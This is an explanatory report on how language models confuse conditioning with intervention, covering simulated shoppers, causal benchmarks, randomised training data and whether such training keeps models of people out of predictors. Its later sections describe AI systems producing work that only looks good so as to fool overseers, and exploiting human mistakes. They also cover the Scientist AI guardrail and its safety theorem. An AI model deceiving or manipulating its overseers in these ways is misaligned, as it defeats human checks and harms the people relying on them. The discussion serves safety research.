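If a researcher sets the price of coffee in every shop, 65% of shoppers buy it at $5 and 35% buy it at $8. When the researcher doesn't set the price, a shopper who finds the coffee at $8 is probably in an expensive shop. In that case, 53% of shoppers who find it at $5 buy it, compared with 47% of those who find it at $8. The higher price seems to reduce the share of shoppers who buy by 6 percentage points, but the actual reduction is 30.

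### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, compared a model's simulated shoppers with real people. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whether a customer who sees a product at a given price in a grocery store would buy it. They tested 40 popular products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular Walmart price, and sampled 50 answers for each product at each price. They also surveyed 1,000 Americans (991 after exclusions), who each saw all 40 products at random prices.

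People became less willing to buy as the price rose, but the model's demand curve was an inverted U, with fewer purchases at both low and high prices. The curve kept this shape when the researchers excluded the price of zero, which is probably rare in the training data.

In other prompts, Gui and Toubia left blanks for facts that should stay fixed when only the price changes: what the customer paid last time, what a competing product costs, and how many days remain before the product expires. The model filled in higher values for all three when the current price was higher. Setting today's price can't change what someone paid last month, so the model failed the earlier-facts test.

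These assumptions could explain the curve. Milk at a fifth of its usual price may be about to spoil, and other brands may be cheap too, so a shopper has reason not to buy it. However, the model filled in the blanks and made its purchases in separate runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the assumptions caused the purchases.

Gui and Toubia blame the prompt rather than the model. If a researcher uses the same words for two questions with different correct answers, any model that gets one right will get the other wrong, however advanced it is. Extra detail can make the question more ambiguous. In one of their examples, a customer has just read an article about sugar and health, and sees cola with 39 grams of sugar per can at $4.99. The researcher might be asking about the effect of the article, the sugar or the price.

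### A prompt as an observation

An earlier account of prompting, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), predicts this behaviour. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text that people collect from the world. On this view, a prompt conditions the model on the prompt's text having appeared. The model infers what state of the world probably produced that text and continues from there. Hubinger and colleagues call this an *observation conditional*, because the condition is that someone observed the text, whether or not the text is true.

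A model can infer earlier events from later ones. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably already there yesterday. The model's inferences depend on the information it has. Given a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with data on his Bay Area childhood might infer an earthquake.

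A price in a prompt is evidence about the shop, like the treasure in the earlier example, and a better predictor would draw sharper conclusions from it. Even the sentence "a researcher set this price at random" is only another observation, since a prompt has no do() operator. But if that sentence is true, it serves the same purpose as the flag that marked the coin-toss days at the dam, and conditioning on both the sentence and the price gives the interventional answer. This works only if the model takes the sentence as true and draws the right conclusion from it. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether their account fits models trained on human feedback, as most chat assistants are.

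In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) derive the same problem from the order of events. A real person's traits come first, then the treatment, then the response. In a simulation, the researcher supplies a few traits l and the treatment a, and the model fills in the remaining traits u afterwards. Those remaining traits therefore follow P(u | a, l), just as the weather in the dam's log depended on the gate's position. In a randomised experiment on people, they would follow P(u | l), because the treatment cannot change traits the participants already had.

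Lin and colleagues looked for this effect in newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. Each simulated user began with only an age and a sex. In one experiment, the user read a statement favouring one answer to a political survey question. In two others, the user chatted with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about a particular book or film. The researchers then asked each user about traits that the treatment should not affect, such as race, citizenship and political party. They measured the share of answers that would have to change for the two versions of an experiment to match.

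They found substantial differences, which they call *user drift*, across models and experiments. Some difference would arise by chance, and a leading statement might change how real people describe their politics, though not their race. The evidence is mixed on whether better inference makes drift worse. In the film experiment, the two models that the researchers expected to be worst at inferring context hardly drifted, but one of them, the small Gemma 3, drifted especially far in the survey.

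### Why adding detail helps only up to a point

An obvious remedy is to state the missing facts in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to infer them from the price. Gui and Toubia gave GPT-4o mini the age, income, household size and other details of 500 simulated customers per product. This improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it.

Adding a competitor's price to the prompt made simulated customers react too sharply to price differences. When a rival cola cost $8.26, the regular price of the Coca-Cola pack, they bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price, or prefer one brand anyway. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem with nappies. When Huggies cost 30 cents, the model almost always chose Pampers if they were cheaper, but demand for Pampers mostly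 fell gradually as their price rose above 30 cents.

Adjusting for a fact in a prompt differs from adjusting for it in records, because a prompt that mentions a rival's price draws the simulated shopper's attention to it. Psychologists call the resulting overemphasis *focalism*. A statistician who adds a column for rival prices doesn't change what shoppers noticed when they chose.

To measure the trade-off, Gui and Toubia used a panel of people who had answered the same pricing survey and taken psychological tests. They described the panel members to a model in increasing detail. The table shows the mean absolute error (the average gap between the predicted and actual probabilities of buying, from 0 to 1) at selected stages.

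| Facts in the description | Error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic facts | 0.225 |
| Plus how readily the person spends money (15) | 0.097 |
| Plus two measures of impatience (17) | 0.099 |
| Plus risk aversion (18) | 0.141 |
| Plus seven further scores (25) | 0.203 |
| Plus five personality traits (30) | 0.193 |

Adding one well-chosen fact cut the error by more than half, but adding 15 more then doubled it. The researchers added the facts in only one order, so the increase may be due more to particular facts, such as risk aversion, than to the number of facts.

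Lin and colleagues also found that the choice of facts matters. They asked the simulated users about further traits, drew answers at random from both versions of the experiment, and added the same answers to a user's description in each version. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the drift in several models. Adding religion, and then answers to questions closely tied to the treatment and the outcome, reduced it. In the chats, the method worked for many models but did little for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Less drift doesn't necessarily mean more realistic responses. Fixing a rival's price in the prompt prevents the model from inferring it, but a prompt that did this still produced the implausible Coca-Cola curve.

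### Stating that the price is random

Gui and Toubia prefer to fix this by describing the experiment to the model. Their original instructions told the model to act as a customer, while the new ones tell it to act as an expert predicting how a customer will answer a survey. The new instructions also explain that the price is drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer sees one price without knowing about the random draw. This change reduced GPT-4o mini's error from 0.532 to 0.397. It reduced the error of every OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%.

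The original prompt's error of 0.532 is worse than predicting 50% for every product and price, which can't be wrong by more than 0.5 on average. The new prompt also changed several things at once. It gave the model a different role, and the midpoint of its price range revealed the regular price. A cleaner test would keep the role and range the same and vary only whether a lottery or a shop manager picked the price.

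The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the human survey, using three groups of products for training and a fourth for testing. They repeated this with 10,000 records of Amazon purchases mixed into the training data.

| Design stated in training | Design stated in use | Error, survey only | Error, survey and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.134 | 0.233 |
| No | Yes | 0.128 | 0.126 |
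| Yes | No | 0.130 | 0.145 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.113 | 0.120 |

Stating the design in both training and use reduced the error from 0.134 to 0.113 with the survey alone, and from 0.233 to 0.120 with the mixed data. Stating it only in use achieved most of the reduction with the mixed data.

The Amazon records contain only purchases, so a model that confuses them with the survey data will overestimate how often people buy. The description of the experiment helped the model distinguish the two sources. But any distinctive label might have done the same, so the result doesn't show that the model understood what randomising a price implies.

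### When the question is explicit

The original price prompt did not specify which question the model should answer. Other tests include explicit questions about what an intervention would do. Recent models score well on several of these tests, but a high score can be misleading.

CLadder, a widely used test from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions from Pearl's three levels. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on it. Many CLadder questions about average effects give the outcome rate with and without a treatment, then ask whether setting the treatment would raise the rate. Very few of these questions involve a reversal like the one at the dam, so comparing the two rates almost always gives the right answer, and a model that confused seeing with doing would still pass.

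When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and the description of the causal graph from CLadder questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted numbers essential to the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They think the models have probably learned patterns from published CLadder questions. On CounterBench, a similar test about what would have happened otherwise, leading models scored between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on surface features of CLadder's questions scored 79% on CounterBench, so CounterBench probably has exploitable patterns too.

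*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,360 short cases in which an association makes a false causal claim tempting. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. Because the claim is always false, a model that rejected every causal claim would score perfectly. On a smaller set that mixed valid and invalid claims, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 accepted 90% of the valid ones, so a general tendency to reject causal claims doesn't fully explain its low error rate on the first set.

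Geng and colleagues found that five older models identified the flaw in a causal argument in 77% to 91% of cases. But in about half of all cases, they identified it and still gave an answer that didn't account for it.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a harder test that uses newly generated stories and data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and unrecorded soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, so, as with the two shifts at the dam, it doesn't by itself give the average effect of irrigation on erosion across all fields. When the data can't determine an effect, the correct response is to decline to answer.

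All twelve models recovered the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the yes-or-no tasks right, including decisions to decline, on an exam whose mix of problems followed real research. It got 90% right on a harder exam. The most common reasoning error was treating an effect as identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. Some models answered nearly every answerable question but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

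The best current models can therefore distinguish conditioning from intervening when the task makes the distinction explicit. This doesn't show how they interpret a prompt that merely states a price. Lin and colleagues' experiments are closer to that case, and the models they tested still drifted.

### What text can teach about interventions

The text that language models learn from describes interventions as well as observations. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing contains many claims about interventions, for example that holding one variable fixed removes a misleading correlation between two others. A report on a pricing experiment describes what happened when someone set the price, and usually also mentions that the price was chosen at random.

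A model may also learn how to investigate causes. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that agents trained only on recorded behaviour could learn a strategy of experimenting and use it once they were able to act. Explanations in words helped. According to the paper, active learning can still be much more effective, and confounding remains a challenge for passive learners. Experimenting is of little use to a simulated shopper, who has to respond to one price without trying others.

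More interventional training data may not help if observations in the prompt suggest the wrong direction of effect. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small transformers on simulated systems and tested them on 50 systems in which raising x raises y, but a hidden confounder makes x and y move in opposite directions in the records. Each prompt contained four records, and the network had to predict y after an intervention on x. The table compares three networks trained only on interventional questions, each trained and tested with a different kind of record.

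| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The failures with observations alone are unsurprising, since the direction of the effect can't be inferred from those records. When Xun deleted the observations from the mixed prompts, without retraining the network, it got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems, compared with only 4 of 8 when he kept the observations and doubled the number of interventions. These networks are tiny, and Xun chose systems where observations are misleading. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about pasting a shop's past sales into a prompt about a price experiment.

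### What a prompt cannot repair

A prompt can make clear which question the researcher means, but the model may still not use that information. *RAudit* (2026) describes models that were given a description of a randomised trial and then justified their conclusion with "historical trends", although the trial alone was sufficient.

Changing a prompt's wording also can't correct a model's errors about the world. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that if a model's observational probabilities are wrong, its interventional answers aren't guaranteed to be right, even if it has the correct causal graph. In the coffee example, a model could correctly treat the price as random and still give the wrong answer because its estimate of how many shoppers use expensive shops is wrong.

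In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) classify better prompts and fine-tuning as heuristic repairs, which aim to make simulated people interchangeable with real ones. They contrast these with statistical calibration, which uses some human responses to correct for differences between simulated and real responses. Under explicit assumptions, calibration keeps the estimate valid and costs less than an experiment that uses only human participants.

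*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes one such combination of human and simulated experiments, and treats the simulated treatment as randomised by construction. Researchers can assign prompts to the model at random, but if Lin and colleagues are right, this doesn't keep the simulated person the same across prompts, so the human responses have to correct for that too.

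In Gui and Toubia's study, fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on human survey answers reduced its error by 0.40, even with the ambiguous prompt. Describing the experiment reduced the error by 0.14 without fine-tuning and by 0.02 with it.

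## Does learning the effects of interventions keep models of people out of the predictor?

At the dam, the chance of a flood with the gate set open is 9.6%. This figure depends on the river and the weather but not on the operator, so a predictor trained to give such answers may not need a model of him. It may still need models of people, because they affect the data in other ways too. AI safety researchers disagree about how much there is to gain from keeping such models out of the predictor.

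### The argument over human models

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, uses the term *human model* for what a system learns about people's preferences, approval or thinking. Kumar and Garrabrant mainly worry that human models make checks of the system's work less reliable. Suppose engineers want an AI system to design a transit network. They first test the system on invented cities and like its designs. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows nothing about people. But a system that has learned what planners approve of may have found a design that only looks good, which is easier to produce. When engineers reject bad-looking designs and adjust the system, they also favour designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure than a search for such designs inside the system.

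They also argue that knowledge of people makes bugs more dangerous. A sign error in a puzzle-solver's objective makes it fail at puzzles, but the same error in a system that encodes human values could make it pursue the opposite of what people want. A system that accurately predicts people's mistakes is also close to one that exploits those mistakes.

Garrabrant discussed the essay with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in February 2021, and Bensinger (2021) published the conversation as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding models of people had changed. He thought that people inspecting a system might learn to tell whether it was thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of telling whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. A rule against modelling people at all would therefore be easier to enforce, in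 his view.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight and made three objections:

- What a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. A physics system needs little knowledge of them even if people supply the feedback, and a marketing system needs a lot. (He conceded that feedback on how a system reasons, rather than on its results, conveys more about people than he had first allowed.)
- Learning to reason without human examples would probably require something like an evolutionary search. He thought the approach with human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work.
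- Ignorance of people is only a temporary protection. A much more capable system with goals of its own could quickly learn about them while seeking resources.

Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever. He wanted more work on them because their risks differ in kind from those of systems that learn from people, and because few researchers were studying them.

### What interventional training removes

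On the dam's original log, a predictor could lower its loss by 0.085 nats a day by giving probabilities conditioned on the operator's gate choices instead of interventional ones. When a coin flip sets the gate, the gate's position is independent of the weather, and the conditional probabilities have no advantage over the interventional ones.

Randomising also helps when nothing is hidden. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a model that should predict an action's effect can end up predicting the behaviour of whoever collected the data. If s is the present state, s′ the next one and π the collector's policy, the records on average follow

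P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

If the data collector nearly always takes the same action in a given state, the model can ignore the action and predict the outcome from the state alone, which builds the collector's policy into the prediction. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) shows this in a video model trained on near-expert robot demonstrations. The model ignored the commanded action and generated a scene closer to success. A model trained on data chosen to show the effects of different actions followed the command.

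But randomising the gate removes only the reward for modelling the person who used to set it. Suppose the predictor also sees whether the head teacher upstream closed the school early. In the original log, this information lowers the best achievable loss by only 0.022 nats a day, because the gate already reveals much about the weather. When a coin sets the gate, the same information lowers the loss by 0.096 nats a day. Randomising the gate therefore more than quadruples the reward for learning what the head teacher's decisions mean, partly because the coin sometimes keeps the gate shut in storms, which makes knowing the weather more useful.

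### What it leaves

The interventional distribution, Σ P(u) · P(y | x, u), leaves out the chooser's policy, but both of its factors may describe people. Suppose farmers in the valley move their cattle when they see the gate open, so that, whatever the weather, they leave them in the fields on only 20% of days with an open gate but 90% of days with a shut one. Setting the gate open would then drown cattle on 9.6% × 0.2, or 1.9%, of days. If the farmers ignored the gate and left the cattle out on 90% of days, the figure would be 8.6%. Both are correct interventional answers for the habits assumed, and a predictor has to capture those habits to get them right. Driving planners need interventional forecasts because other drivers react to what the planner's car does.

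The hidden variable u may be a state of mind. In an experiment on coffee prices, for example, u includes how much each shopper likes coffee. A random price reveals nothing about the shop, but a shopper's responses to several random prices reveal their tastes more clearly than purchases at prices a manager chose. Estimating those tastes helps a predictor predict the responses, so in this case better interventional data produces a better model of people.

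Many predictors are also trained to predict the choice itself. A language model trained on the dam's log would predict each entry in turn, including the gate's position. If the log records the weather first, that column removes the confounding from the flood forecast, but the model can lower its loss on the gate entry by 0.248 nats a day by learning how the operator responds to storms. This is almost three times the gain from using his numbers in the original flood forecast. Leaving the gate entry out of the loss would remove the new gain, as would setting the gate by coin flip.

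A general-purpose model is trained on a great deal of other text by and about people, which developers can try to filter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), removing harmful knowledge from training data shows promise, but it is hard to be sure that none remains. The report lists weapon development as an area where filtering may work relatively well. Knowledge of how people decide would be much harder to filter, because it appears throughout novels, news and e-mail. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated environments instead.

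The question can also reveal something about the person asking. Suppose that on half of stormy days, but only 5% of calm ones, engineers ask what would happen if they set the gate open. Storms then make up 71% of the days on which somebody asks. With the gate set open, floods occur on 29% of those days, compared with 9.6% of all days. For a predictor that has learned when people ask, 29% is the correct answer, even though the question is about an intervention. The engineer's decision to ask is a human-chosen input that nobody has randomised. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly say that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who set them.

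### Remedies that model the chooser

Some methods for estimating the effects of interventions first model the policy whose influence they are meant to remove. The table is based on the methods' definitions, not on measurements of trained networks.

| Method | Does training estimate the chooser's policy? | Does the deployed predictor keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | No | No, but if a confounder is missing, the predictions still depend on the policy |
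| Propensity weighting | Yes | No, the analyst can discard it after computing the weights |
| Instruments | Usually, with private information averaged out | No, forecasts need only the outcome model |
| Proxies | Only in some versions | No, but it may keep the habits of the people behind the proxies |
| Randomised data alone | No, the lottery's odds replace it | No |
| Randomised data with records | In some versions | Often, explicitly or as part of a biased estimate |

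*A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (2021) describes TARNet, a network for outcome regression. Its shared layers feed two outputs, one that predicts the outcome with treatment and one that predicts the outcome without it. The training objective scores only these predictions, so the network is not trained to model why a patient received the treatment.

Propensity weighting models how people choose the input, but it can learn only how the choice depends on recorded facts. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) fits the policy by logistic regression and notes that the result is not the true policy, which also depends on the hidden confounder. The fitted policy is therefore a partial model of the chooser that leaves out their private information.

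*Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) presents a proxy method that fits both an outcome model and a propensity model. The simpler proxy correction at the dam needed no model of the operator, but it depended on how often the ferry company cancelled on stormy days. On days with an open gate, the flood rate rose by 0.633 points for each one-point rise in the cancellation rate. That slope would be 0.475 if the company cancelled on 90% of stormy days instead of 70%, so a predictor that stores the slope contains information about the company's habits.

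Methods that combine experiments with records often keep the part learned from confounded records. *Combining Observational and Randomized Data for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2022) trains a network on records and corrects it with a bias term learned from randomised data, so the deployed predictor still contains the network that the choosers' policy distorted. Gasse and colleagues train a single model that represents the policy explicitly, in its equation for non-randomised choices. An analyst who needs only interventional answers could delete that equation after training.

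Two recent methods try to remove information about the policy from the network's internal representation. *CAETC* (2026) trains one part of the network to predict the next treatment from a representation of the patient's history, while training the representation to make that prediction impossible. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) instead directly penalises the representation for containing information about who gets treated.

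Neither can remove everything the policy depends on without making its predictions worse. If the dam's log records the weather, the weather predicts the operator's choice, but the flood forecast needs it too. A representation that reveals nothing about his choice would have to leave the weather out. *CAETC* also bounds the prediction error for an invertible representation, from which the full history can be recovered. Such a representation still contains whatever the history revealed about the doctor's choice.

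### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues accept that a useful predictor will model people. Their design, Scientist AI, is meant to predict people's plans and lies as accurately as anything else. They aim to make it safe by never rewarding it during training for the effects of its answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, contrasts this with chat assistants, which are trained to please users and so are rewarded for how people respond.

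The design first requires each record in the training data to be marked either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as a communication act, which states who said something, where and when. Most text is a communication act. For example, a line from the Flat Earth Society's website is recorded as something the society stated in 2025. Whether the statement is true becomes a hidden variable, and training must include the statement's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made the claim.

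If the dam operator wrote "storm expected" in his handover note, the data would record that he wrote it. The storm would be a separate hidden variable, which could also help explain the school's closure and the flood. The predictor would therefore estimate the operator's private information explicitly. Bengio and colleagues classify people's intentions and beliefs as unobservable, so the predictor can only assign them probabilities.

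The predictor must also treat publishing its own answers as an intervention, since a flood forecast, for example, may lead farmers to move their cattle. Adding do(published forecast = q) to a question may change the predictor's probabilities for later events but must not change those for earlier ones, so the earlier-facts test becomes a condition of training. The paper suggests meeting this condition by training on interventional statements generated from sampled causal graphs, and on small practice cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome.

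The requirement does not apply to every human choice. For a night when the operator opens the gate, the predictor should still output 28.3%, because his choice is ordinary evidence about the weather. An engineer who wants the effect of a standing order has to ask about setting the gate. Even then, the original log is consistent with both the real valley and one where opening the gate causes floods, so a predictor with only that log should divide its probability between them according to prior information about dams.

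The central requirement is that training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or is likely to happen, when people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions by how well they performed after release, but it allows training on a fixed set of coin-toss records from the dam. The design also forbids any loop in which a predictor's own published answers generate its training signal. This conflicts with Douglas and colleagues' proposed remedy for self-delusion, which is to retrain a model on its own actions and their real results. Scientist AI may learn from the consequences of its earlier answers only if those consequences appear as ordinary records in a later training run.

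Separate code around the predictor controls whether to publish an answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much publishing the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with publishing nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a separate limit for the whole deployment.

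### What the safety theorem proves

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

The definitions of R and C sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors in any band. If R were one in a million and C were 100, for example, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

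The proof is short. The dangerous share of each band is at most R before training, and training multiplies it by at most C, so afterwards it is at most C · R. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit. The only hard part is showing that C and R are small, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They present this only as an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence. The errors could easily be related, because a predictor that failed to recognise slow manipulation would misjudge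 most of those turns for the same reason.

Drawing random networks and testing them can't measure R either, because a random network almost never has a low loss. The paper proposes searching for dangerous predictors within a band, and acknowledges that this can show that R isn't small but can't show that it is.

The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm. The paper formalises this as a symmetry and illustrates it with a random walk that published forecasts can push left or right. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer the walk to a point five steps right of the centre from both sides of that point, because it would have to treat the mirror-image point in the same way. It can still steer the walk to the centre, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry does not rule out all steering.

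The safety case also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data. The paper gives requirements for labelling the data but no finished procedure. According to the paper, the predictor should not start from an existing language model, so the argument doesn't apply directly to today's systems.

The design only partly answers Kumar and Garrabrant. It would remove the reward for impressing a human judge, but the predictor would still have the knowledge needed to do so. Someone could build an agent around the predictor and use its model of people to manipulate them, and the paper says its guarantees do not prevent this. Garrabrant's concern about oversight also partly remains. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor's hidden variables to be statements in ordinary language, which people can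 inspect, but they acknowledge that the network might encode beliefs that never appear in those statements.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have published

Researchers could measure how much of the choosers' policy a network retains after different kinds of training. No published experiment appears to have compared networks trained on human choices with networks trained on randomised ones in this way.

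The closest work is on board games. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained networks on two sets of Othello games, one of about 140,000 championship games and the other of more than 20 million games of random legal moves. The random games are like the dam's coin-toss log because they reflect no strategy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that a network trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, while one trained on synthetic games did well. For this reason, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained chess networks on random games as well as human and computer ones. These tests measure the networks' knowledge of the game, not of the players. Karvonen read players' skill from the activity of a chess network trained on human games, but compared that network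 only with an untrained one.

A direct test using the dam example would simulate 500 operators who all open the gate on 90% of stormy days but open it on anywhere from 0 to 90% of calm days. Each day's record would name the operator on duty. If the log omits the weather, the flood rate after an operator opens the gate ranges from 40% down to 9.6%, and is lower for operators who open it more often on calm days, so a network has to learn something about each operator to predict well. The test would train identical networks on five versions of the data.

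| Training data | Reward for learning operators' habits |
|---|---|
| Operators choose, weather missing | Yes |
| A coin chooses, weather missing | None, and the habits are not in the data |
| Half of each, with a flag for coin days | Yes, on unflagged days |
| Operators choose, weather recorded | None, although the habits are in the data |
| Same, but the network also predicts the gate | Yes |

The next step is to fit a simple readout that estimates an operator's calm-day rate from the network's activity when it processes his name. Fitting the readout on 400 operators and testing it on the other 100 ensures that it cannot succeed by memorising names. An untrained network gives a baseline, much as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares trained layers with random ones to isolate the effect of learning.

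The coin-toss network serves as a check on the readout. It should score no better than the baseline, because its data contain nothing about the operators' habits. The fourth network tests whether removing the reward is enough, since its data include the operators' choices but its task doesn't require information about their habits. The third should retain that information even if it answers every flagged question correctly, which would show that correct interventional answers don't guarantee a network free of models of people.

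The same networks could test for the opposite effect if the records also named the head teacher and showed whether the school closed. If head teachers differ in how readily they close the school, the second network should contain more information about them than the first does, because the gate is no longer evidence of the weather.
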